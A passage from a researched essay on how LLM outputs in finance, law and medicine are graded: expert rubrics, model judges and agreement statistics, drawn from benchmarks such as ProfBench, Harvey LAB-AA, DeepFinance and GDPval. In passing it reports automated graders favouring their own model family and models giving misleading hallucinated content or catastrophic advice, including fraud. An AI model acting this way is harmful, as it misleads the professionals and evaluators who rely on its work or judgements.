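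When Szymanski and colleagues put the same questions to lay people, GPT-4 agreed with the lay people 80% of the time in both fields. The researchers suggest that this is because developers tune models mostly on lay people's preferences. If so, GPT-4's judgements reflected the general public's standard. This supports the claim that experts define what counts as an error. For example, it takes someone who treats anxious patients to say that the length of a long, accurate answer is a fault, because nothing in the wording shows it.

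Experts can't always state their standards in advance. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs changes their criteria. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) observed this pattern in developers and calls it "criteria drift". It compares the developers to teachers who revise a marking scheme after seeing what students commonly get wrong. According to *RubricCraft*'s (2026) summary of the finding, some criteria exist only in relation to the outputs that people have seen. A rubric that an expert wrote last year may therefore omit a fault that only this year's models make. For example, a new model might mention a tax refund but put it in a hidden column of a spreadsheet.

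Revising criteria doesn't always improve them. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), domain experts set criteria before and after seeing a model's outputs. After seeing the outputs, they were more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability, and some of their other themes became less common, possibly because the examples had narrowed their attention. Changing criteria also makes comparisons unfair unless the experts regrade earlier outputs, since a model tested in May is judged by different criteria from one tested in March.

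### Twelve weeks with a development team

In the summer of 2025, Szymanski joined a university team that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching. The team had three developers, and its experts were consultants from the university's teaching centre. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports on 12 weeks of meetings, messages and interviews.

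The developers first drafted evaluation criteria from online advice on good practice and found them too generic. One of them guessed that such criteria would get the team to six out of ten, and that experts' input would raise this to nine. The team held three 90-minute workshops with two experts each. The experts made the criteria more descriptive and looked for cases where a model judge's scores differed from their own. Several found it hard to remember that they were assessing the criteria and not the chatbot. They also couldn't see how changing the wording would affect the judge's scores, so they made only minor edits.

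The team next asked experts to grade the chatbot's conversations. For each one, an expert had to read the whole exchange, decide which criteria applied, and give a rating with a reason. This soon proved too tedious, so the developers took over the grading, confident that they had learned how the experts would apply the criteria. They also used the model judge, although its scores could shift when they changed its prompt.

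The experts thus helped set the standard but did little of the grading. Nobody tested whether the developers graded as the consultants would have, and some of the developers' decisions suggest a different aim. One developer reasoned that if most outputs got a perfect score on a criterion, the criterion might not be important. That makes sense when the goal is to tell two models apart, but a consultant might still insist on keeping a confidentiality criterion that every model meets, because a single failure could harm a lecturer's career. The study shows how expert grading can lapse, but it covered only one team at one university, so it can't show how often this happens.

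### What Bridgewater's investors could not put into words

In finance, a study of what investors choose to read comes close to testing unwritten standards. The hedge fund Bridgewater worked on it with Thinking Machines Lab, which provides tools for training models. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published in June 2026, describes six tasks from investors' daily work. Three involve deciding whether a document is relevant, for example whether a central bank document signals the direction of interest rates. The other three mostly involve finding where the boilerplate starts in an email or report.

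Investors found these tasks trivial but got stuck when they tried to explain their decisions. For example, they thought an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland was irrelevant but one about share prices falling after he threatened new tariffs on China was relevant, although both mix geopolitics with finance.

Accuracy in the study means agreement with the investors' labels. Averaged over the six tasks, it was as follows:

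| Model and preparation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Leading models, told only what the task was | About 50% |
| Best leading model, with the best prompts | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, an open model, before training | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-235B after training on the corrected labels | 84.7% |

The investors wanted at least 80% before they would trust a system in their daily work, and only the trained model reached that level. It also cost 13.8 times less to run per task.

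The researchers first bought labels from non-experts, but models trained on these did badly because the labels were often wrong. To save the investors' time, the researchers trained a model on the non-experts' labels and tested it on the same documents. Where the model's answer differed from the original label, an investor decided which label was correct. This method could miss mistakes that the non-experts made consistently, because the model would learn to repeat them.

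The study supports the case for experts, since people outside the profession could not supply the standard. It also supports the opposing case, because a model learned enough of that standard to satisfy the investors. Most of the improvement over the simplest prompts came from better instructions, many of which the investors wrote. They suggested, for instance, that models sort news into relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant, with a small company's stock market listing in the middle group. It seems that the investors could put much of their judgement into words when asked, and that training on examples supplied some of the rest.

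The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* notes that the figures come from an internal evaluation by Bridgewater and Thinking Machines. Both companies have an interest in the result. The researchers trained the model on a Thinking Machines product, and Bridgewater's version of *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* says the firm is building an "artificial investor" to match or exceed its human ones. The study doesn't show that the investors' choices of what to read led to better investments. Its tasks also involve sorting documents, which is easier than grading another model's analysis of them.

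### Does judgement fade without practice?

An analyst who has checked hundreds of valuations by hand knows where the errors tend to be, while one who has only approved a model judge's summaries may not. Supporters of expert assessment therefore argue that a bank that automates its grading today may have nobody in ten years who can write a good rubric or tell when the judge is wrong.

This is plausible, since many professions train their juniors by having them check work. In the 2026 ethnography, the consultants gave up grading within a single summer project, which shows how easily the practice can stop. But Szymanski and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's judgement got worse. To test the claim, a bank could have some analysts keep grading outputs while others read only a model judge's reports, and a year later give both groups memos with planted errors.

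If the claim is true, it justifies regular practice for experts, which could take a few hours a month. It would not require them to grade every output.

The ethnography also documents a more immediate threat to the supply of expertise. One consultant felt they were giving "all my tips and tricks" to a system that might take over their job. The consultants participated partly because they trusted their university, and they said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial company. Experts at a bank or a law firm may have more reason to withhold some of what they know.

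### Disagreement, fatigue and polished writing

Experts' grades are themselves open to doubt, as the largest expert-graded study of this kind illustrates. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 experts wrote 413 questions, 74 of them in finance, based on European business cases they had worked on. They then spent more than 4,000 hours grading the answers of six models. Two experts independently scored each answer on five qualities, marked it against a checklist for that question, and ranked the six answers. A question counted as solved if an answer averaged at least 3 out of 5 and met at least 60% of the checklist.

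The best model, Claude Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the questions. Experts' own answers to 33 of the questions scored 92.4% when graded by other experts who did not know who had written them. The design accounts for part of this gap, because the people who wrote those answers had also written the checklists and had reworked each question until a weaker model met no more than 60% of its checklist.

Pairs of experts agreed only loosely on how to rank the six answers, with a Kendall's tau of 0.34. Arnal and colleagues argue that such differences matter little over many questions. The ten harshest graders and the ten most lenient ranked the models almost identically, except that the harsh group could not separate the top two. This is a good answer for anyone who wants to rank models, but it helps less when a bank needs to know whether one particular memo is sound, because the bank would get the view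 of whichever expert was free. Some disagreement is also legitimate, as when a lender and a buyer want different cash flow figures.

As a model judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro ranked the six models in the same order as the experts, with far less effort. Arnal and colleagues object that it exaggerated the differences. It gave Fable 5 an average of 4.54 where the experts gave 4.14, and Mistral Large 2.72 where they gave 3.04. This could change a decision that depends on a pass mark. If the mark were 3, for example, Mistral Large would pass on the experts' scores but fail on DeepSeek's.

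Expert fatigue is a harder objection to answer. In the university project, one consultant could do only two or three simulated conversations before they became repetitive, and EuroExec's experts needed about five hours to grade six answers to one question. Arnal and colleagues concede that adding new models becomes harder over time because they lose access to the original experts. Bridgewater's approach of sending experts only the contested cases reduces their work, but it requires a reliable way to find those cases.

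Polished writing sways experts too. The models' judgments at first seemed legally valid to the Polish examiners, who said of GPT-4.1's draft that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". After reading it carefully, they gave it 37. GPT-4o gave it 88, which suggests that its score was based on how the draft looked at first. But the examiners were an official committee whose job was to read closely, and a reviewer with many memos to approve has less time to correct a first impression. An expert who skims may do no better than the physicians who caught at most about a third of the planted errors in patient messages.

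## The mixed position: experts write the criteria and models apply them

An expert who grades 500 memos about the same company mostly repeats the same checks. Once she has worked out that the company's $60 million tax refund matters, she only has to check whether each memo mentions it. Supporters of the mixed position conclude that an evaluation needs her expertise only to write the rubric, which a model judge can then apply to any number of outputs.

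The mixed position assumes that experts can state their standards in advance, which the work on criteria drift gives some reason to doubt. It also assumes that checking a criterion takes much less skill than writing one.

### From an expert's knowledge to a score

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure in detail. The benchmark, from NVIDIA, has 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. In one finance task, the model must write a memo on how IFFIm, a body that funds vaccination, raises money on capital markets and whether other causes could raise money the same way.

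A specialist with a doctorate, an MBA or equivalent experience writes the task and then 15 to 60 criteria for it. Each criterion has to make sense on its own, and the specialist justifies it and weights it from 1 (additional) to 4 (critical). One criterion for the IFFIm memo is that it "states that a breach of IFFIm's liquidity policy could negatively impact IFFIm's rating profile". Writing that criterion takes some knowledge of bond markets, but checking whether a memo meets it takes very little.

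A reviewer from the same field then recommends keeping or improving each criterion. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of strict reviewing, but it also suggests that a firm takes a risk if it uses one expert's rubric without review.

Next, a model judge receives one response and one criterion, without the original task, and answers yes or no. The score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria.

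Specialists spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, or 800 to 1,600 hours for all 80, including the time spent marking three models' responses by hand. Running the chosen judge over half the dataset costs $0.70.

The experts' verdicts can be used to test how well models apply the criteria. Other specialists re-marked 1,127 of the 7,347 verdicts, and agreement was almost perfect, with a Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two graders) of 0.912. The judge that Wang and colleagues chose, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, had a macro-F1 of 78.7 out of 100 overall and 72.2 in finance. Macro-F1 averages how well a judge identifies the criteria that a response meets and those that it fails. Since the experts rarely disagreed, vague criteria probably don't explain most of the judge's errors.

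Even so, the judge's score for each of the three models was within 1.3 points of the score based on human verdicts. Mistakes in both directions largely cancel over hundreds of criteria, but they would not reliably cancel in a single memo.

The choice of judge matters even when the rubric is good. A small model, GPT-4.1-nano, scored responses from OpenAI's o3 14.5 points lower than the experts did, but those from Grok 4 only 0.7 points lower, a gap that could easily reverse a ranking. For the judge that Wang and colleagues chose, the difference between the most and least favoured models was 0.5 points. They picked the judge and its settings on the same data, so this figure probably slightly understates the judge's bias.

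*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) applies the same procedure to the files that junior investment bankers produce, with an average of 150 criteria per task. The judge is an agent that can open a spreadsheet and run code on it. It also receives a document on the conventions that bankers learn in training, which suggests that the criteria did not contain all the expertise it needed.

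*FinAutoRubric* tries to get more use from each hour of experts' time. Experts reviewed a bank of 1,224 criteria covering 200 kinds of analyst task, and a system uses the matching entry to generate a rubric for each new question. The entry for a credit report, for example, requires a supported conclusion about the borrower's credit. Because the entry applies to credit reports in general, it can't mention a tax refund in one borrower's accounts for this year, so the system has to find the refund when it generates the rubric.

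### Partial credit, penalties and all-or-nothing rules

Many rubrics also have negative points for serious faults. The usual formula, which OpenAI's HealthBench applies to health conversations with criteria from physicians, is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all criteria met, including negative points}}{\text{maximum positive points}}$$

Suppose an expert writes four criteria for the valuation of a company:

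- +10 if the discount rate, which converts future cash into today's money, is correct
- +6 if net debt, meaning borrowings minus cash, is correct
- +4 if the valuation states its assumptions
- −8 if it cites an invented source

The maximum is 20. A valuation with the correct discount rate, stated assumptions, the wrong net debt and an invented source earns 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 points, or 30%. Other rules give it different scores:

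| Valuation | Points with penalty | Equal weights | All-or-nothing | Zero if a source is invented, otherwise points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong net debt, invented source | 30% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only fault is an invented source | 60% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Only fault is the wrong discount rate | 50% | 75% | 0% | 50% |
| Only fault is unstated assumptions | 80% | 75% | 0% | 80% |

With equal weights, avoiding invented sources counts as a fourth criterion, and the last three valuations get the same score. An all-or-nothing rule cannot separate any of them. Under the points rule, the valuation with a fabricated source scores higher than the one with no invented sources but the wrong discount rate. Many analysts would prefer the second, because a reviewer can check a discount rate on the page but must search for a source to learn that it doesn't exist. An expert who agrees could raise the penalty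 for fabrication or make it disqualifying.

Partial credit suits drafts that a professional will revise anyway. If only the net debt is wrong, an analyst can correct one cell and keep the rest. It also suits comparisons between models, since a rule that gives nearly every model zero does little to show which is better.

All-or-nothing rules suit work that people will rely on as it stands, or that they can't correct without redoing it. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB, an Open-Source Long-Horizon Benchmark* (2026) describes such a task from Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms. An agent has to review contracts for the $458 million purchase of a fictional software company and write a memo on the clauses that take effect when the company changes hands. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine planted legal issues, and the memo passes only if it meets all of them. If the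 memo found only eight of the issues, lawyers would have to review the contracts again to discover the missing one.

The drawback is that the result depends heavily on the length of the rubric. If an output has a 99% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all of them is 84% for a rubric of 17 criteria, 58% for 55 and 22% for 150. If the judge's errors are also independent, a judge that wrongly fails 1% of criteria would reject a flawless output about 42% of the time on a rubric of 55 criteria.

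A compromise is to require a model to meet only the most important criteria. In BankerToolBench, criteria have weights of 1, 3, 5 or 10, and bankers checked that failing any criterion with a weight of 10 would make the work unfit to show a client. GPT-5.4, the best model tested, met a little over half of the criteria but passed every critical one on only 2% of the tasks. Nearly all of its work therefore had at least one fault that bankers consider unacceptable, but a bank that saw only the partial-credit score might expect work that just needs finishing.

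### The hallucination gate in Harvey LAB-AA

Artificial Analysis runs its own version of Harvey's benchmark, with 120 private tasks in 24 areas of legal practice. The rubrics have 44 to 90 criteria each, with a median of 55. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) justified the all-or-nothing rule on the grounds that lawyers' work has to meet a high standard.

Version 1.1 adds a check for hallucinations, which are statements that the model made up or that misstate the source documents. When Harvey asked legal experts to choose between pairs of outputs, hallucinations were a main factor in their choice between otherwise thorough outputs, according to Artificial Analysis. The rubrics had therefore left out something that mattered a great deal to the experts whose standard they were meant to express.

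A model first lists statements in the output that may be false and quotes the evidence. A second model call, acting as a sceptic, checks each suspected error against the same documents and confirms or dismisses it. If a hallucination would mislead a reader on a substantive point, the whole task scores zero. Otherwise, the score is the share of three model judges that found every criterion met.

The gate changes the ranking considerably, as these results from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* show:

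| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Muse Spark 1.3 met more of the criteria than any other model in the top 15, but ranked tenth. Its legal work contains more than one seriously misleading statement per task, yet looks the most thorough of the group when judged on the rubric alone.

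The check covers only the facts of the matter, not citations of case law and statutes, so a memo that relied on an invented court decision could still pass. Artificial Analysis also reports how many outputs came within one or two criteria of a full pass. It counts missed criteria instead of using percentages because a 98% score allows more misses on a rubric with 90 criteria than on one with 44.

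### DeepFinance and its 84 criteria per task

*DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) applies expert rubrics to much longer work. The benchmark, which Julius Research published in November, has 21 private-equity and investment-banking tasks that take a professional 27 hours on average. Each task comes with about 19 files, some of which contradict one another. Finance professionals wrote and verified an average of 84 criteria per task, compared with about 17 in the finance part of PRBench, an earlier benchmark with expert rubrics.

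The criteria cover the agent's output, workflow and judgement, and graders see a record of its work as well as the finished files. In one task, an investor has to decide what to offer for a company called Corliss. The seller wants $50.5 million at completion and another $3 million if two new parts go into production. The experts' solution offers $50.803 million in cash and no later payment. To reach it, the agent has to notice that the buyer may choose the completion date, and that waiting until 1 April lowers the necessary price by $1.25 million. Every attempt by the leading models missed this saving, although several had found the clause about the date.

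The score is the share of criteria met, without weights or penalties. In the Corliss task, which has 136 criteria, the price recommended to the investment committee counts as much as last year's revenue. An early mistake can also make an agent fail many criteria, because later figures depend on earlier ones. Hahn and colleagues warn against treating the number of failed criteria as the number of separate reasoning errors.

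OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 57.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 49.5% to 66.2%. The benchmark has only 21 tasks, so the difference between GPT-6 Astra and the next three models, which scored between 54.3% and 54.8%, was not statistically significant. One of those three, GPT-6.1 Sol, cost $1.17 per task, compared with $6.73 for GPT-6 Astra.

Hahn and colleagues do not say whether the graders were people or models. They tested 22 model configurations ten times on each task, which makes 4,620 outputs and roughly 388,000 verdicts, so models almost certainly gave most of them. Human experts and AI agents reviewed every task to confirm four things:

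- The files contained enough information to complete the task.
- The evidence supported the reference solution.
- The rubric accepted valid solutions.
- A failed criterion reflected the agent's work and not a fault in the reference, the grader or the software.

Reviewers also traced disputed grades back to the source files and the record of the agent's work. This is a sensible way to find unfair failures, but it is less likely to find undeserved passes because nobody has much reason to dispute them. Hahn and colleagues do not report how many grades reviewers disputed or how often the graders agreed with an expert, so the quality of the grading is much harder to assess than the quality of the rubric.

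### Should a judge see the whole rubric or one criterion at a time?

Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, RAND, 2026) recommends giving the judge the whole rubric in a single prompt. Zhang, Li and colleagues at Google (2026) developed RubricsTree, a set of more than 100 separate yes-or-no criteria for health advice, and found that using it gave much better agreement with experts than having a judge work from broad principles.

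Dev and colleagues used four sets of responses that experts had already graded. They measured the average distance between the judge's mark and the experts' mark, as a percentage of the marking scale. They split rubrics in two ways but tried neither on all four sets.

Another model, o4-mini, broke a general rubric into a small tree of subcriteria for judging 235 school essays and 596 responses to harmful requests. This made all five judges less accurate. GPT-4o's error rose from 11.9% to 15.5% on the essays and from 10.5% to 19.6% on the harmful requests.

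For 48 answers about biology, experts had already listed the points that each answer should contain, and each judge checked one point at a time. The three smaller judges became more accurate. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error, for example, fell from 26.3% to 15.5%. The two larger judges became slightly less accurate, though this could be due to chance. The same method made all five judges less accurate on the fourth set, records of AI agents ordering DNA.

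The health criteria in RubricsTree came from a panel of eight researchers and engineers and one physician, who reviewed about 4,000 real queries to an assistant that uses data from wearable devices and blood tests. A model selects the relevant criteria for each query. A different panel of six experts then assessed the results. The intraclass correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' scores was 0.876 with RubricsTree, up from 0.291 with the older judge, and Cohen's kappa rose from 0.431 to 0.787. Only one of the six experts was a physician, so this is weaker evidence of agreement with clinicians than it may sound.

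| | RAND, essays and harmful requests | RAND, biology and DNA orders | RubricsTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the separate criteria | A model split a general rubric | Experts' own rubrics | A panel led by a physician |
| Alternative | The original rubric, whole | The same rubric, whole | A different judge with broad principles |
| Judges | Five models without extended reasoning | The same five | Gemini 3 Flash |
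| Measure | Distance from experts' marks | Distance from experts' marks | Intraclass correlation and kappa |
| Better method | Whole rubric | Mixed for biology, whole for DNA orders | Separate criteria |

The studies changed different things, so they don't really conflict. Zhang and colleagues replaced broad principles with specific expert criteria and also separated them, so their result can't show how much of the gain came from the separation. Dev and colleagues kept the substance of each rubric and changed only its form. The studies also tried to match different kinds of grades. In Dev and colleagues' study, experts gave each essay one overall mark from 1 to 6, which a sum of marks for its parts may not reproduce. Zhang and colleagues calculated kappa criterion by criterion, and both people and models should find it easier to agree on whether a response mentions a patient's blood pressure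 than on how good the response is.

GPT-4o did better on single German tax statements than on whole Polish judgments, which fits this reading. The specific content that experts supply seems to matter most, and sending criteria one by one seems to help mainly when the judging model is weak. The biology set comes closest to testing this directly, but it has only 48 answers and its judges are old models.

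Separate checks also cost more, since the judge has to read the output again for each criterion. With the whole rubric in one prompt, GPT-4.1 graded 47 essays in 10 seconds for about $0.19, while a person took five hours and cost $300. GPT-4.1's marks on the essays were 3 percentage points closer to the experts' marks than the human graders' were, and there was no clear difference on the biology answers. But the human graders were administrative and research assistants without expertise in the subject. RAND's figures make a good case against hiring lay graders, provided that somebody has already paid for expert grades to check the judge against.

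### What the author of a rubric did not foresee

The main objection to the mixed position is that rubric scores cannot reflect faults or merits that the rubric's author never thought of. Muse Spark's results on Harvey's benchmark are direct evidence that faults can be missed. The model met 96% of the lawyers' criteria, and its misleading statements were not penalised until Artificial Analysis added a separate check.

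One remedy, as in that check, is to write some criteria about kinds of fault. The expert who wrote "−8 if it cites an invented source" didn't need to guess which source a model would invent. But a judge needs to know more to apply broad criteria. In AA-Briefcase, the business benchmark from Artificial Analysis, the judge never sees the files that an output cites and is instructed to assess whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed". An invented source with a plausible title and page number would pass. Harvey's judges can check citations better because they have the case documents. To catch a mistaken legal principle, they would also need to know the law, which the rubric was meant to make unnecessary.

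A judge can miss even a fault that experts foresaw if it never receives the relevant criterion. The model that selects criteria in RubricsTree matched the experts' selection about 81% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may occasionally leave out rare criteria that are critical for safety.

Merits that the rubric's writers did not foresee are harder to deal with. The DeepFinance rubric for Corliss gives a point for recommending an all-cash offer without the later payment. This follows from the investor's rules, which ignore new products with less than an 80% chance of reaching production, and the chance that both parts do so is 76.95%. An analyst might argue that the company is so close to the threshold that a smaller later payment would be a better deal for both sides. An investment committee might want to hear that argument, but an answer that made it would lose the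 point. The rubric does allow a "justifiable alternative" for the price, but it differs by only $1,000 ($50.804 million instead of $50.803 million). Reviewers can make sure that a rubric accepts every valid solution they know of, but not the ones nobody has proposed.

How much this matters in practice depends on whether outputs that do well on the foreseen qualities also do well on the unforeseen ones. BankerToolBench partly tests this, because bankers also rated outputs without the rubrics, by how close each was to something they would send to their boss. They rated none as ready to send. Lau and colleagues found a cutoff in the rubric score that separated outputs needing at most light edits from the rest, and this split closely matched the bankers' ratings. Rubrics with 150 criteria therefore seem to reflect bankers' overall opinion fairly well, at least when most of the work is poor. The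 relationship is weaker at the top of the scale, and Lau and colleagues caution that work scoring above 95% can still be unfit for a client.

The objection therefore becomes more serious as models improve. When outputs meet half of the criteria, the rubric captures most of the difference between good and bad work. The leading models on Harvey's benchmark meet 89% to 96% of the criteria, and some of them differ most in the number of hallucinations, which the original rubrics did not measure.

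Experts who write a rubric have to return later to read recent outputs and add criteria, so writing it is not quite a one-time job. The mixed position makes this revision less work, because a model judge can apply a new criterion, such as one about hidden spreadsheet columns, to every stored output, often in an afternoon.

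## Do model judges agree with experts as well as experts agree with each other?

A bank that has a model judge apply its analysts' rubric will want to know how often the judge agrees with its analysts. It can't expect perfect agreement, because analysts disagree among themselves. Researchers therefore usually have two or more experts grade the same outputs, measure how often the experts agree, and use that rate as the target for the judge.

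Agreement between experts is a sensible yardstick, since no judge can agree with two people who contradict each other, but a judge can exceed it. Suppose that for every pair of memos, 80% of analysts prefer the same one. Two analysts picked at random will both choose the popular memo 64% of the time and the unpopular one 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. A judge that always chooses the popular memo will agree with a random analyst 80% of the time. This may partly explain why GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other on MT-Bench, the set of chat questions that Zheng and colleagues used.

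Equal rates of agreement can also hide very different mistakes. Suppose two analysts agree on 70 of 100 memos, and the other 30 are all close calls about tone and layout. A model judge also agrees with each analyst on 70 memos, but its disagreements include every memo that leaves out the $60 million tax refund, which makes it dangerous to rely on.

Agreement between model judges and physicians does not show that either is right. Both tend to overlook omissions, and when they overlook the same one, it counts as a success in an agreement study.

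### GDPval: professionals grade 44 occupations

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison using tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, including finance. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the 1,320 tasks on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished work, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation.

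Experts in the relevant occupation graded each model by looking at the request and the files, then ranking two or more unlabelled pieces of work. A comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times and three experts graded each attempt, so each model required 1,980 comparisons, or about a year of full-time work for one expert.

Grading in GDPval was not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. The experts could also weigh style and appearance alongside correctness. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 results, matched or beat the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons and did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was more accurate. Since a verdict can reflect both presentation and correctness, two graders who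 agree on the winner may have picked it for different reasons.

Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a professional. In about 23% of these ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better. In about 29%, the expert called it bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% catastrophic, a category for failures such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. The most common verdict was that the work was usable but weaker than the professional's.

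They also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. A verdict counts as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if it prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. If $H$ is an expert's verdict and $A$ is the automated grader's, their agreement is

$$1 - |H - A|$$

so a tie set against a win earns half credit. On this measure the automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

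These figures leave out 12 of the 220 tasks, which the automated grader often couldn't grade or was less likely to grade reliably. The grader had no internet access, could run only Python, lacked some fonts and processed sounds other than speech poorly. OpenAI still recommends expert grading and doesn't consider the automated grader a full substitute.

### How large is a five-point gap?

Two graders who each preferred the model half the time, at random and without ties, would agree on half the tasks. The experts' agreement with each other was about 21 points above that baseline, and the automated grader's agreement with experts was about 16 points above it, so the five-point gap is roughly a quarter of the experts' margin over chance. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't report Cohen's kappa because their verdicts have an order (a tie lies between a win and a loss), but a weighted kappa can handle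 ordered verdicts and would have made the comparison easier to read.

The model judge may fall more than five points short of the best possible grader. If experts split in the same proportion on every task, their 70.8% agreement implies a split of about 82 to 18, and a grader that always sided with the majority would agree with a random expert about 82% of the time. If instead the experts were unanimous on some tasks and evenly divided on the rest, no grader could do better than 70.8%. The highest achievable agreement is presumably between these two figures, but it can't be calculated from the experts' average agreement alone.

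Average agreement also depends on which models are in the sample. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, since experts and the automated grader could easily tell their work from a professional's. Some of this higher agreement is due to chance. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work only 12.5% of the time. Ignoring ties, two graders who chose it that often at random would agree 78% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-5, whose work experts preferred 39% of the time. Adding weak models to a study will raise the average without improving the grader.

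The automated grader fell furthest short of experts when grading the work of capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with self-preference, since the grader is also an OpenAI model. This makes the grader less reliable for a bank choosing between OpenAI's best model and a competitor's. The bank also can't tell how well the grader handles financial work from an average over 44 occupations, only about five of them in finance.

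A grader that experts could trust would be worth a lot outside benchmarks as well. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a professional who has a model attempt a task, reviews the result, and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

$$M + R + (1 - w)H$$

where $M$ is the model's time, $R$ is the time for the review, $w$ is the share of attempts that are good enough, and $H$ here is the time the task takes by hand. On average, a task took 404 minutes by hand and a review took 109 minutes. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than a professional, but with the review and the redone work included, the professional finished only 1.12 times faster than without it. If a judge could do the review instantly and as well as an expert, the same formula would give about 1.6. A judge that disagrees with experts a third of the time would instead pass some bad drafts and send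 back some good ones, and the calculation leaves out what a catastrophic mistake would cost.

### GDPval-AA: the same tasks with model judges

Artificial Analysis uses the 220 open tasks for its benchmark, GDPval-AA, without expert graders. According to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge in the first version. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it with a rotating panel.

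In the current version, 2.1, the panel consists of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. As in AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis sends each comparison to only one of the three, and it always chooses Gemini for tasks that involve audio or video. The judge receives the task, the reference files and two models' submissions, labelled A and B at random. Artificial Analysis uses the verdicts to calculate Elo ratings.

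After an initial round, the benchmark mostly pairs models with similar ratings, because a win over an equal gives more information about a model's rating than a win over a much weaker one. GPT-4 agreed least with people on MT-Bench when it compared such closely matched models.

The ratings do allow for judges of different quality. In the usual form of the statistical model that Artificial Analysis uses, called Crowd-BT, the chance that judge $k$ prefers submission $i$ to submission $j$ is

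$$\eta_k\,p_{ij} + (1 - \eta_k)(1 - p_{ij})$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the chance that $i$ is better, given the two models' ratings, and $\eta_k$ is the judge's quality. A judge with a quality of 1 chooses as the ratings predict, and one with a quality of 0.5 chooses at random. But Artificial Analysis estimates quality from past GDPval-AA judgements, which came from models. If all three judges preferred a good-looking memo that omits the tax refund to a plain one that explains it, their verdicts would be consistent and the formula would not reveal the mistake.

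Artificial Analysis describes no check of these judges against experts in its account of how GDPval-AA works. OpenAI's figure of 66% doesn't apply to them, because it is for a different grader, which compared a model's work with a professional's, while GDPval-AA compares two models' work. For its legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis tested whether judges favoured their own model families and found minimal bias, but that doesn't show that the judges apply the same standards as a lawyer.

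The human baseline has also caused problems. In June, Artificial Analysis set human performance at 1,000 on the scale. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, an encyclopaedia entry on the benchmark, gives the leading model at the time, Claude Fable 5, a rating of 1,818. Under the standard Elo formula, a model with an 818-point lead would beat the human baseline about 99% of the time. In OpenAI's own test, experts had judged GPT-5.2, an earlier and weaker model, at least as good as the professionals in 70.9% of comparisons, according to Dataquest's *OpenAI launches GPT 5.2 with advanced research capabilities*.

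Fable 5 may have been much better than GPT-5.2, and Elo ratings can exaggerate when few comparisons are directly between the top models and people. It's also possible that model judges rate models' work more highly than professionals do. A few hundred expert comparisons would help distinguish these explanations. Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, criticised the benchmark that month for relying on AI judges and for an unclear human rating.

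Version 2.1 no longer uses people to fix the scale and instead sets one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* had Claude Opus 5.5 in first place with 1,866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Each rating has a margin of about 26 points either way, so the order of the three means little. The margins cover uncertainty in the ratings based on these judges' choices, but not the possibility that experts would have chosen differently.

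Expert-graded GDPval scores have become less prominent. OpenAI reported one for GPT-5.2, but the benchmark tables in its September 2026 announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* don't include GDPval. They do include version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then incorporated GDPval-AA, where model judges grade the same 220 tasks as the professionals. Artificial Analysis has since dropped GDPval-AA from the Index, starting with version 5.0.

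### Finance, law and medicine

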